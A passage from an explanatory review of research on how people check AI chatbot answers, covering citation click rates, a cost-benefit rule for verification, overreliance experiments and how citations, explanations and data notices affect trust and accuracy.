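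There is good evidence that *v* can be very small. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot supplied working links with its answers, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened came from those links. Counting only clicks on the chatbot's citations would have missed nearly all the checking and made the participants look almost as passive as Pew's panel. The search button made it unusually easy to go elsewhere, so *v* may be larger for ordinary chatbot users.

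Click counts can also miss checks made through previews. On desktop computers, Wikipedia readers hovered over a footnote to see the reference far more often than they clicked through to the source. In reports from Asta, a research assistant built on a database of scientific papers, clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts that support the claim. A researcher might get all the evidence they need from the card and never visit the paper's page. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analyzed logs from February to August 2025 and found that people used the supporting citations more as they gained experience with the tool.

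As for *w*, none of these logs records what was at stake. A search for an actor's age counts the same as a search for a drug dose, so an overall rate of 1% doesn't show whether people open the sources more often when an error would be costly.

Clicks can also overstate how often people check what they read. Wikipedia readers clicked references more often on short and low-quality articles, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that readers wanted information the article lacked. Likewise, many ChatGPT users who visited an outside site may have gone there to use a tool or buy something.

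Even so, the low rates matter for errors that readers can catch only by opening the full page. A preview may be enough to show that a cited document is irrelevant, but it probably would not have helped the voter with the 2024 election page, because the matching sentence left out the year.

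## What does checking cost, and when is it worth the effort?

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. By that standard, many of the people in the logs who didn't click made a sensible choice, because most questions don't matter much. But people have to decide whether to check before they know if the answer is wrong, and they often misjudge how likely that is.

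### Solving mazes with an unreliable AI

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice, not a fixed flaw in human thinking. Accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, while verifying it or doing the task alone takes more. People weigh that effort against what they gain from being right, often without noticing.

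In one study, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could catch the error by tracing the route.

Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where solving the puzzle without help took the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but were harder to follow, and people who got them did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. In another version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.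 People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A citation is often more like the written directions than the blue line, because the reader has to match the evidence to the claim. It can also be weaker evidence, because a web page may be wrong, whereas a wall in a maze proves that a route is blocked. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction in which effort and reward change people's behavior than to how strongly they would affect the use of citations.

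### A rule for deciding when to check

A check pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose someone who values their time at $30 an hour asks a chatbot two questions. One is how old an actor is, to settle a bet. The other is how much notice to give before leaving an apartment, where a mistake would cost an extra month's rent. The numbers are invented.

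| | Actor's age | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is wrong (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance the check reveals it (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $2 | $1,200 |
| Expected saving (*p × d × L*) | $0.16 | $96 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | $1 (2 minutes) | $10 (20 minutes) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

A check breaks even when the error rate equals *c* / (*d × L*). For the bet, checking is worthwhile only if more than 62% of such answers are wrong, while an error rate of about 1% is enough for the notice period.

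The rule compares one check with no check. To choose between two checks, the tenant should compare each one's benefit minus its cost. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" might cost 25 cents' worth of time and catch one error in ten, for a net gain of $11.75. Reading the tenancy rules has a net gain of $86. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of users' replies to chatbots, makes a similar distinction between links, which let people inspect outside evidence, and requests for confirmation, which can send people back to the system that made the claim.

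A check that seems careful can still be useless if *d* is low. The voter who opened the 2024 election page had almost no chance of catching the error without looking for the year. The rule also leaves out the risk that a check turns up a bad source and leads someone to abandon a correct answer.

### What happens when people underestimate the risk

If the tenant believes that only 1% of such answers are wrong when the true figure is 10%, the expected saving seems to be $9.60, just less than the $10 cost of checking. The tenant therefore skips a check that would save an average of $86 after that cost.

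Given this check's cost and chance of success, the tenant should check whenever more than $125 is at stake, but will do so only above $1,250. The mistake causes losses only between those amounts, because below $125 checking isn't worthwhile and above $1,250 the tenant checks anyway.

Someone who believes an AI answer carries no risk of error has no reason to check it, however high the stakes. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on AI errors in legal work, recounts that lawyers in early sanctions cases repeatedly said they hadn't known an AI could invent information. They had a lot to lose, but as far as they knew, there was nothing to check for. Underestimating the risk can also be self-sustaining, because people who rarely check rarely find the errors that would change their minds.

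### What goes into the cost

Opening a cited page is usually quick, but the reader then has to find the relevant passage, which may take longer if the citation points to a whole document. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, notes that health professionals may not have time for this.

If a source is paywalled, the reader has to pay a fee, go through a library's website, or make do with the abstract. Reading only the abstract keeps *c* down but also lowers *d*, because an important exception may appear only in the full text. Judging the source can also mean looking up its author or publisher elsewhere.

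Technical language makes checking slower, even for experts. In *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking long AI-written research reports, specialists with PhD-level knowledge verified claims. Someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, although both subjects belong to the same field.

Checking also interrupts the task. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses said they used AI for drafting and switched to Google or official documents to verify facts. One legal partner refused to rely on AI for current law without verifiable evidence of how the AI was kept up to date.

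These costs add up in different ways. The reader opens and judges each source once, but has to find and compare a passage for each claim:

total cost = (sources × cost per source) + (claims × cost per claim)

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that reports averaged about 78 in-text citations in one round of tests and 74 in another, with many pointing to the same publications. At two minutes per claim and four per source, checking a report with 78 cited claims and 25 sources would take more than four hours. Difficult material would probably take longer. *DeepFact* found that a single hard claim could take hours to check, and that one report could contain hundreds of claims.

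Few readers will spend that long, and most don't need to. The rule applies to each claim separately, so a reader whose decision depends on three of the 78 claims could check just those three in about 18 minutes, even if each had a different source.

### Sixteen researchers at work

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) reports an observational study of 16 academic researchers using language models on tasks they had already planned. Each worked for about half an hour while thinking aloud, then gave an interview. The team didn't tell them beforehand that it was studying verification. Most participants used ChatGPT-4o, and others used Gemini, Perplexity or Copilot.

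The participants tried to check whether references existed, whether the authors and journals were reputable, and whether the papers were relevant and contained what the model's answer attributed to them. They had trouble at every stage. One asked three times for sources on a new research area and got fabricated references and the same two partly relevant links. Two others followed links that led to a missing page or the wrong one.

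Finding the passage often took a lot of work. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results, then found the idea by searching without the word "theory". Other searches failed because the model had rephrased the source or participants couldn't remember its exact wording. To judge a source's authority, participants had to leave the chatbot for Google Scholar or a directory of researchers. Some papers had promising titles but turned out to be about something else. The study doesn't describe paywalls as an obstacle, perhaps because universities pay for access.

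A check could also mislead. One participant opened a paper's page and discarded the paper because it was labeled a systematic review, which it was not.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. This is consistent with the rule up to a point, since an error does little harm until someone uses it. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six participants also noticed errors and ignored them. One saw that the model had written GPT-4 where the paper said GPT-4V, and decided that it didn't matter for the task.

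A successful check could make the next one less likely. After confirming one quotation, a participant accepted the next two without checking them. People who knew a subject noticed when something was wrong, while newcomers often didn't check at all. Newcomers have more need to check because they are less able to spot an error, but checking takes them longer.

The study probably missed many skipped checks. People thinking aloud mention the decisions they notice making, and they may not notice a quick decision to move on.

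### What people say decides it

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

A quarter of respondents said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. These criteria are close to the rule, since the first affects *L* and the other two help estimate *p*. Others went by gut feeling and checked answers that seemed strange. Intuition takes little effort, but it catches only errors that look odd, and a wrong date or dose can look ordinary.

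Another respondent trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", and 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Taken literally, this mixes up *p* and *L*, since an answer doesn't become less accurate because someone needs it to be correct. The respondent may have meant that they would skip the check when little was at stake.

The 38% figure is probably too high, because some people who said they always verified also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content.

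People don't always check AI answers when the stakes are high, either. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 cases, described on Reddit, of people using AI for real legal problems. In a minority of cases, people compared several models or asked other Reddit users to evaluate the advice, but far more often they didn't mention checking it. Some of them may have checked without saying so.

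### Does money bring back "I don't know"?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of stakes. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

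In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment and outcome | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
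|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In Study 2, money had no significant effect on how often participants declined. Study 3 reminded participants of the payment on every question, and they declined significantly more often, both with and without AI. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, and money made a significant difference only among participants who saw the advice. In all three studies, participants with AI and money at stake still declined far less often than those with neither.

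In Study 3, people who had AI and stood to earn a bonus got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got the other 76% wrong. That works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

Their confidence helps explain why they didn't. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those with money at stake but no AI. If their real chance of being right were 73.5%, answering would earn nearly 5 cents per question. Raising the stakes can't fully correct behavior based on such a mistaken estimate of *p*.

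Money reduced reliance. In Study 3, participants asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so the experiments don't show whether money led to more verification. The sums were also tiny, and larger ones might have had a larger effect.

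Telling people when they are wrong may help them reject faulty AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a set of experiments with 1,372 people, access to an AI raised accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants in one experiment received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%. The bonus raised *L* and the feedback revealed the real *p*, but because the same people received both, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

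### Who should bear the cost?

Ryser and colleagues leave most of the responsibility with users, because language models can't reliably signal their own uncertainty. Users also know best what they will do with an answer, but they may be poorly placed to check it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* objects that AI legal advice shifts checking onto the people least equipped to do it.

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. They call much of the work of checking AI answers "invisible labor" because it doesn't appear in usage logs. Thirty-one of the students verified answers outside the language model, and 22 had stopped using one for particular tasks. One student stopped asking for research papers because sorting through the fakes took at least as long as finding real ones. The researchers conclude that a model saves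 time only if prompting it and then checking and repairing its work takes less effort than the old method.

Professionals have more expertise, and they sign the work. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that scientists remain morally responsible for tasks they delegate to a model. Penalties can give professionals a reason to check on behalf of the people an error would harm. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it.

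If professionals have to check everything, though, the tool may not be worth using. Yuvaraj's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to verify it by hand, which often leaves them with a negligible net gain. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal site, replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking isn't new work. It also notes that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. A practitioner answers in the comments that no data is needed, because a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

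The critique is right that only the extra checking should count against AI. The practitioner is right that fabricated cases create some extra checking, but how much is an empirical question. The amount probably varies by task. A lawyer can check a redrafted paragraph against the original, but has to look up every case in a research memo.

The argument for putting more of the burden on developers is that they can foresee the errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* treats AI falsehoods as a predictable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and says this changes the analysis of liability. Developers can also save effort on a scale that users can't. If 10,000 people check the same AI summary and a link to the exact passage saves each of them two minutes, the total saving is more than 300 hours.

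However, extra checking tools can give users more to do. *VArify* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI answers about food science, warns of this and suggests showing an overview first, with details only where something looks doubtful. The system's developers don't yet know whether their design reduces the effort or only moves it to other parts of the task.

Developers can best make a passage or a date easier to find, and professionals can do checks that their clients couldn't do well. Neither can judge the stakes without knowing what the answer is for, so someone who uses a chatbot without a professional still has to decide which claims are worth checking.

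## Do citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or only raise trust?

Citations can do both, even for the same answer. Adding links, even useless ones, slightly raises people's ratings of how much they trust an AI answer. Informative links also make people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when they have to decide what the right one is. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments run in 2024.

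### Links that led nowhere

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested 4,927 US adults on nine answers copied from Google's AI Overviews. The queries included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw them without.

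Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant but very small. They were larger among people without a college degree. A general explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust, and highlighting passages that other web pages might contradict lowered it by 0.16.

The researchers made altered versions of seven of the nine answers by replacing one link in each. Five of the replacement links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each participant in the group with links saw three of the altered answers. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

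Li and Aral's experiment doesn't show that an answer with only fake links would gain as much trust as one with good links. They changed only one link per answer and left any others working, and the margin of error allows for a drop in trust of about 0.05, half the total effect of having links. The result is therefore narrower than their conclusion that links create trust even when they are broken or invented.

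A better example of misplaced trust arose by accident. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation wrongly recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title was enough to reveal the mistake.

Links also significantly raised trust on two other topics, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. The effect was not significant for vaccines, healthcare, gun control, immigration, taxes or climate change. Each topic had only a ninth of the ratings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, including on the health questions. A separate test did suggest that the effect varied by topic.

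People with links also spent about 6 seconds longer on each page and clicked 0.33 more times. The count included clicks anywhere on the page, even on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. The extra attention faded after the first few answers. The researchers found no sign that people lost trust if their first answer had a bad link, but the estimate was so imprecise that it could have missed a drop twice as large as the whole benefit of having links.

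### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences. For some participants, software then searched Google for pages related to the answer and attached the top one or the top five as numbered citations. Hovering over a number showed the web address. Some participants got random addresses taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might have cited a page about taxes.

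| Citations shown | Average trust (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Participants who saw one or five citations trusted the answers significantly more than those who saw none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

According to the paper's summary, the increase held even for random citations. But the paper doesn't report a test comparing all answers with random citations to all answers without citations, and a difference of 0.13 is small enough to be chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

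The 0.27 gap in trust between valid and random citations is also puzzling, because hardly any participants could have known which kind they were seeing. They had to hover over a citation to learn that its address was irrelevant, and they hovered in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). When people did check a random citation, average trust was 7.55, roughly 0.7 below the level for valid citations. A drop of that size in a tenth of the answers would lower the average by only about 0.07, so most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps a chance difference between the 110 people who got valid citations and the 87 who got random ones.

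### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't establish that checking lowered trust, because the study randomly assigned the citations but let participants choose whether to check them. The paper's summary describes the result as a decrease in trust when people checked, which sounds as if checking caused it.

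At least three explanations fit this pattern. Someone may check an answer because they already distrust it, which is what the theory behind the study predicts, since it treats trust as a willingness not to monitor. An answer may also be visibly poor, so that people both check it and rate it badly. Or the check may reveal an irrelevant address and lower the rating. Checking reduces trust only in the third explanation.

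A made-up example shows how large the pattern can be when checking has no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers look odd, and that people check half of those and 5% of the others. They rate the odd answers 6 and the rest 8.5, whether or not they check.

| | Odd answers | Other answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 10 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Not checked | 10 | 76 | 8.2 |

Checked answers score 1.5 points lower, even though no check changed a rating.

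The researchers also expected people who came across a random citation to trust later answers less, but found no drop. Hovering over a citation showed only a web address, so some participants may not have realized that the page was irrelevant.

### Sixteen people with ChatGPT

Neither of these experiments measured whether participants ended up with the right answer, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that did. In the first, 16 people thought aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, including whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could open ChatGPT's sources but not search the web themselves.

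ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they still agreed with it in 9 of them. Their average confidence in those wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than in the right ones.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant noticed only after looking at the sources. In 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, though, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

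### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

The second study was a preregistered experiment, so Kim and colleagues published their plan before collecting data. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of its answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), some included links to three sources, some included both and some neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

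The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta and how often they opened at least one source. The gap is agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones, so it measures how well participants told the two apart.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Gap (points) | Opened a source when right | Opened a source when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
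| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | | |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | | |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 25.0% | 22.1% |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised agreement with both. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained an obvious contradiction. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

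Sources improved people's accuracy, but it remained low. When Theta was wrong, accuracy rose from 21.8% with no support to 31.8% with sources alone. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it rose from 44.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time and went along with the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time. As in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants chose whether to check, so people who open sources may simply be more careful.

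The people who opened no links also did slightly better than expected, at 24.2% compared with 19.5% for wrong answers without sources. An unopened link gives readers little evidence, so it isn't clear why it would help them reject a wrong answer. Chance may explain part of the difference.

### Which display is best for a more accurate AI?

Current AI systems are right far more often than Theta. If *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a user's accuracy on questions like these is:

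accuracy = a × (agreement when right) + (1 − a) × (1 − agreement when wrong)

Applying this to the agreement rates from the experiment gives:

| Shown with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone are best for the unreliable AI. For the reliable one, sources with an explanation do better, because explanations lead people to reject fewer right answers. By this formula, the combination does better than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues make the same point without giving a threshold.

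The best display also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing sources alone is better if accepting a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, as could be true of a drug dose.

These figures hold only if people would agree with a reliable AI as rarely as they agreed with Theta. They would probably agree with it more often, at least once they had used it for a while. Accepting every answer from the reliable AI would give 90% accuracy, more than any of the four displays.

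### How both results can hold

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine chosen by the researchers, mostly on policy | Participants' own | Difficult factual questions |
| Main result measured | Trust rating | Trust rating | Answer submitted |
| Bad links | One in each altered answer | Every link, for 87 people | None |
| Effect of citations | Slightly more trust | More trust | Less agreement with wrong answers, more with right ones |

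The results differ partly because people can rate a response more highly yet be less likely to accept its answer. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90. Participants' confidence in the answers they submitted also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43, yet they agreed with Theta 10 percentage points less often. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

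Link quality also matters. Theta's sources were real and relevant, and mostly gave accurate information even when its answer was wrong. A participant who doubted a claim about Brazil's population could open a page with the correct figure. In Li and Aral's experiment, the replaced links provided no useful information, and in the other trust experiment, hovering showed only an address. Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken links might not help and could even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

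A page that repeats the AI's error would be even worse. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where web sources often conflicted, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to answer correctly.

The questions also differed in whether a source could settle them. A single page can settle whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but not whether stricter gun control would reduce crime. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of AI responses before and after different kinds of explanation were added. Sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored them for subjective ones.

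Li and Aral's results don't fit that pattern, though. They found a significant effect on the disputed question of police oversight but not on the factual one about vaccines. The type of question may matter, but these studies have conflicting results on how.

Finally, Theta's users had to submit an answer, and the sources were the only outside evidence they could use. People rating their trust didn't have to find out whether the answer was correct. This may be one reason Theta's users opened a source for about a quarter of the sourced answers, far more often than people click the links in Google's AI summaries.

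Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people think once they know the truth. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with source icons and others with statements of the chatbot's confidence. Both kinds of cue slightly changed how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared when they learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever cue they saw. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told the correct answer, so they may go on judging by the cue.

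### What people think a citation proves

Interviews help explain why an unopened link can raise trust. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a university use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. In most cases, a citation convinced them that they didn't need to look further, especially if the answer seemed plausible. One participant liked citations because they showed that the AI wasn't making things up. Another wouldn't visit the cited site because the answer already had the necessary information.

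One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. It cited a site connected to Britain's National Health Service, and the participant took the ".org.uk" address as a sign that the site was legitimate. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the participant saw that it offered a course, with "Thyme" in its name, on how to talk to people in distress. The participant began to wonder whether the answer was true, but still thought its claims sounded logical.

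People also take a link as evidence of how the AI worked. A 17-year-old interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". The teenager had previously followed AI links to fake or nonexistent websites, so a bad experience doesn't necessarily remove the impression. One of the 16 ChatGPT users in the study by Kim and colleagues thought a citation implied that the information came from that source. But the experiments on post-rationalization showed that a model can cite a page it didn't use.

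A missing citation can influence people as much as a citation does. After the experiment with Theta, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against its answer when it gave no sources. A lack of sources is a reasonable warning sign, but it can also lead people to reject a correct answer.

The groups were small, and most of the Copilot users in the study were young women. The interviews show that some people hold such beliefs, but not how common those beliefs are.

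### Citations, explanations and warnings

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features which make checking easier have more reliable effects than general warnings. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the results for Theta and the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier.

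The review cites a trial in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and the general warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how they used its advice. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. More specific warnings look more promising, since descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

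The review's evidence for citations is weaker than its conclusion suggests. It comes mainly from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and the review doesn't include either experiment in which links raised trust. The review also compares citations with warnings only indirectly, because the Theta experiment had no warning and the trial with medical students didn't test citations. The evidence supports giving people informative sources, but it doesn't show that adding links, regardless of their quality, works better than a warning.

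### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

Citations might help because they contain evidence, or they might simply make any answer look better. To find out how much each effect matters, researchers could give people factual questions with wrong AI answers, vary what the citation leads to, and record participants' trust ratings and final answers.

| Citation beside a wrong answer | Agreement if citations work as evidence | Agreement if citations work as a badge |
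|---|---|---|
| A page with the right answer | Falls among people who open it | Rises |
| A page that repeats the error | Rises among people who open it | Rises |
| An irrelevant page | Changes little, or falls | Rises |
| The name of a website, with no link | Doesn't change | Rises |

The last row is the most useful, because people can't open a source that is named but not linked. The page that repeats the error could be outdated, like the voter's page about the 2024 election. The experiment would also need to include right answers, to show whether citations improve people's judgment or only make them more suspicious.

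To measure the effect of checking itself, the researchers could encourage a random half of the participants to open a source. The effect on the people who open one because of this encouragement is then:

effect of opening = change in accuracy ÷ change in the share who open a source

Suppose the encouragement raises the share of people who open a source from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on wrong answers from 27% to 35%. Opening a source then improves accuracy by 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percentage points, for people who open one because of the encouragement. This estimate is valid only if the encouragement doesn't change accuracy in some other way, such as by hinting that the AI is wrong, so the wording would have to be neutral and the same for right and wrong answers.

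Such an experiment would have to be large. Reliably detecting a change of 5 percentage points in agreement, for example from 75% to 80%, would take roughly 1,100 responses per condition. The Theta study had 308 for each combination of answer and support.

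## Do date markers change what people believe or check?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a date beside an AI answer changes what people believe or check. Researchers have varied the citations, explanations and statements of confidence in AI answers, but apparently not source dates, cutoff notes or warnings that information may be outdated. The nearest evidence, from health websites, news and social media, suggests that people care about dates when asked but often don't look at them.

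### What studies of AI answers leave out

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* lists the features that earlier experiments on AI advice have tested, including explanations, expressions of uncertainty, access to sources, citations, and designs that make people think before accepting an answer. The list doesn't include dates, and neither did the experiment by Warren and colleagues on source icons and statements of confidence.

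Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI. The questionnaire covered seven ways of verifying an answer, from reviewing its sources to asking the chatbot how confident it was. It did not include checking the age of the information, so the survey could not identify people who opened a source to look at its date.

In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of language models and disinformation, participants trusted a chatbot less because they noticed outdated or incorrect answers. Their trust also depended partly on what they already knew. People who don't know the current fact need a date most, because they are less able to spot an outdated answer without one.

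People can also believe a wrong date. For *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), a researcher kept a journal of their own chatbot use. The chatbot gave its knowledge cutoff as December 2022, a year too early, and the researcher carried the mistake through the journal before discovering it. This is one person's experience, and the error made the model seem more out of date than it was. A cutoff stated a year too late would be more dangerous because it would make old answers look current.

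### A notice about a chatbot's data

The closest experiment to a test of cutoff notes is in *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues. In October 2023, 508 adults in Germany read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some, chosen at random, also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Everyone then rated the chatbot and its answers.

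The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *f*, which is zero when a factor makes no difference. They decided in advance that anything below 0.15 would be too small to matter.

| Rating | Effect of the notice (*f*) | Link with attitude toward chatbots (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the chatbot | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Credibility of the information | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Objectivity of the chatbot | 0.10 | 0.49 |

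These numbers are easier to interpret as shares of the variation in people's ratings, leaving aside what the other factors explain:

share of variation = f² / (1 + f²)

By this formula, the notice accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in trustworthiness, while people's attitude toward chatbots accounted for about 23%. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but it was below the researchers' threshold.

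Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a question testing whether they remembered being told about the data sources. Excluding them didn't produce a significant effect, so inattention may not be the whole explanation, but a small effect was harder to detect with fewer than 250 people left. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the notice was too generic.

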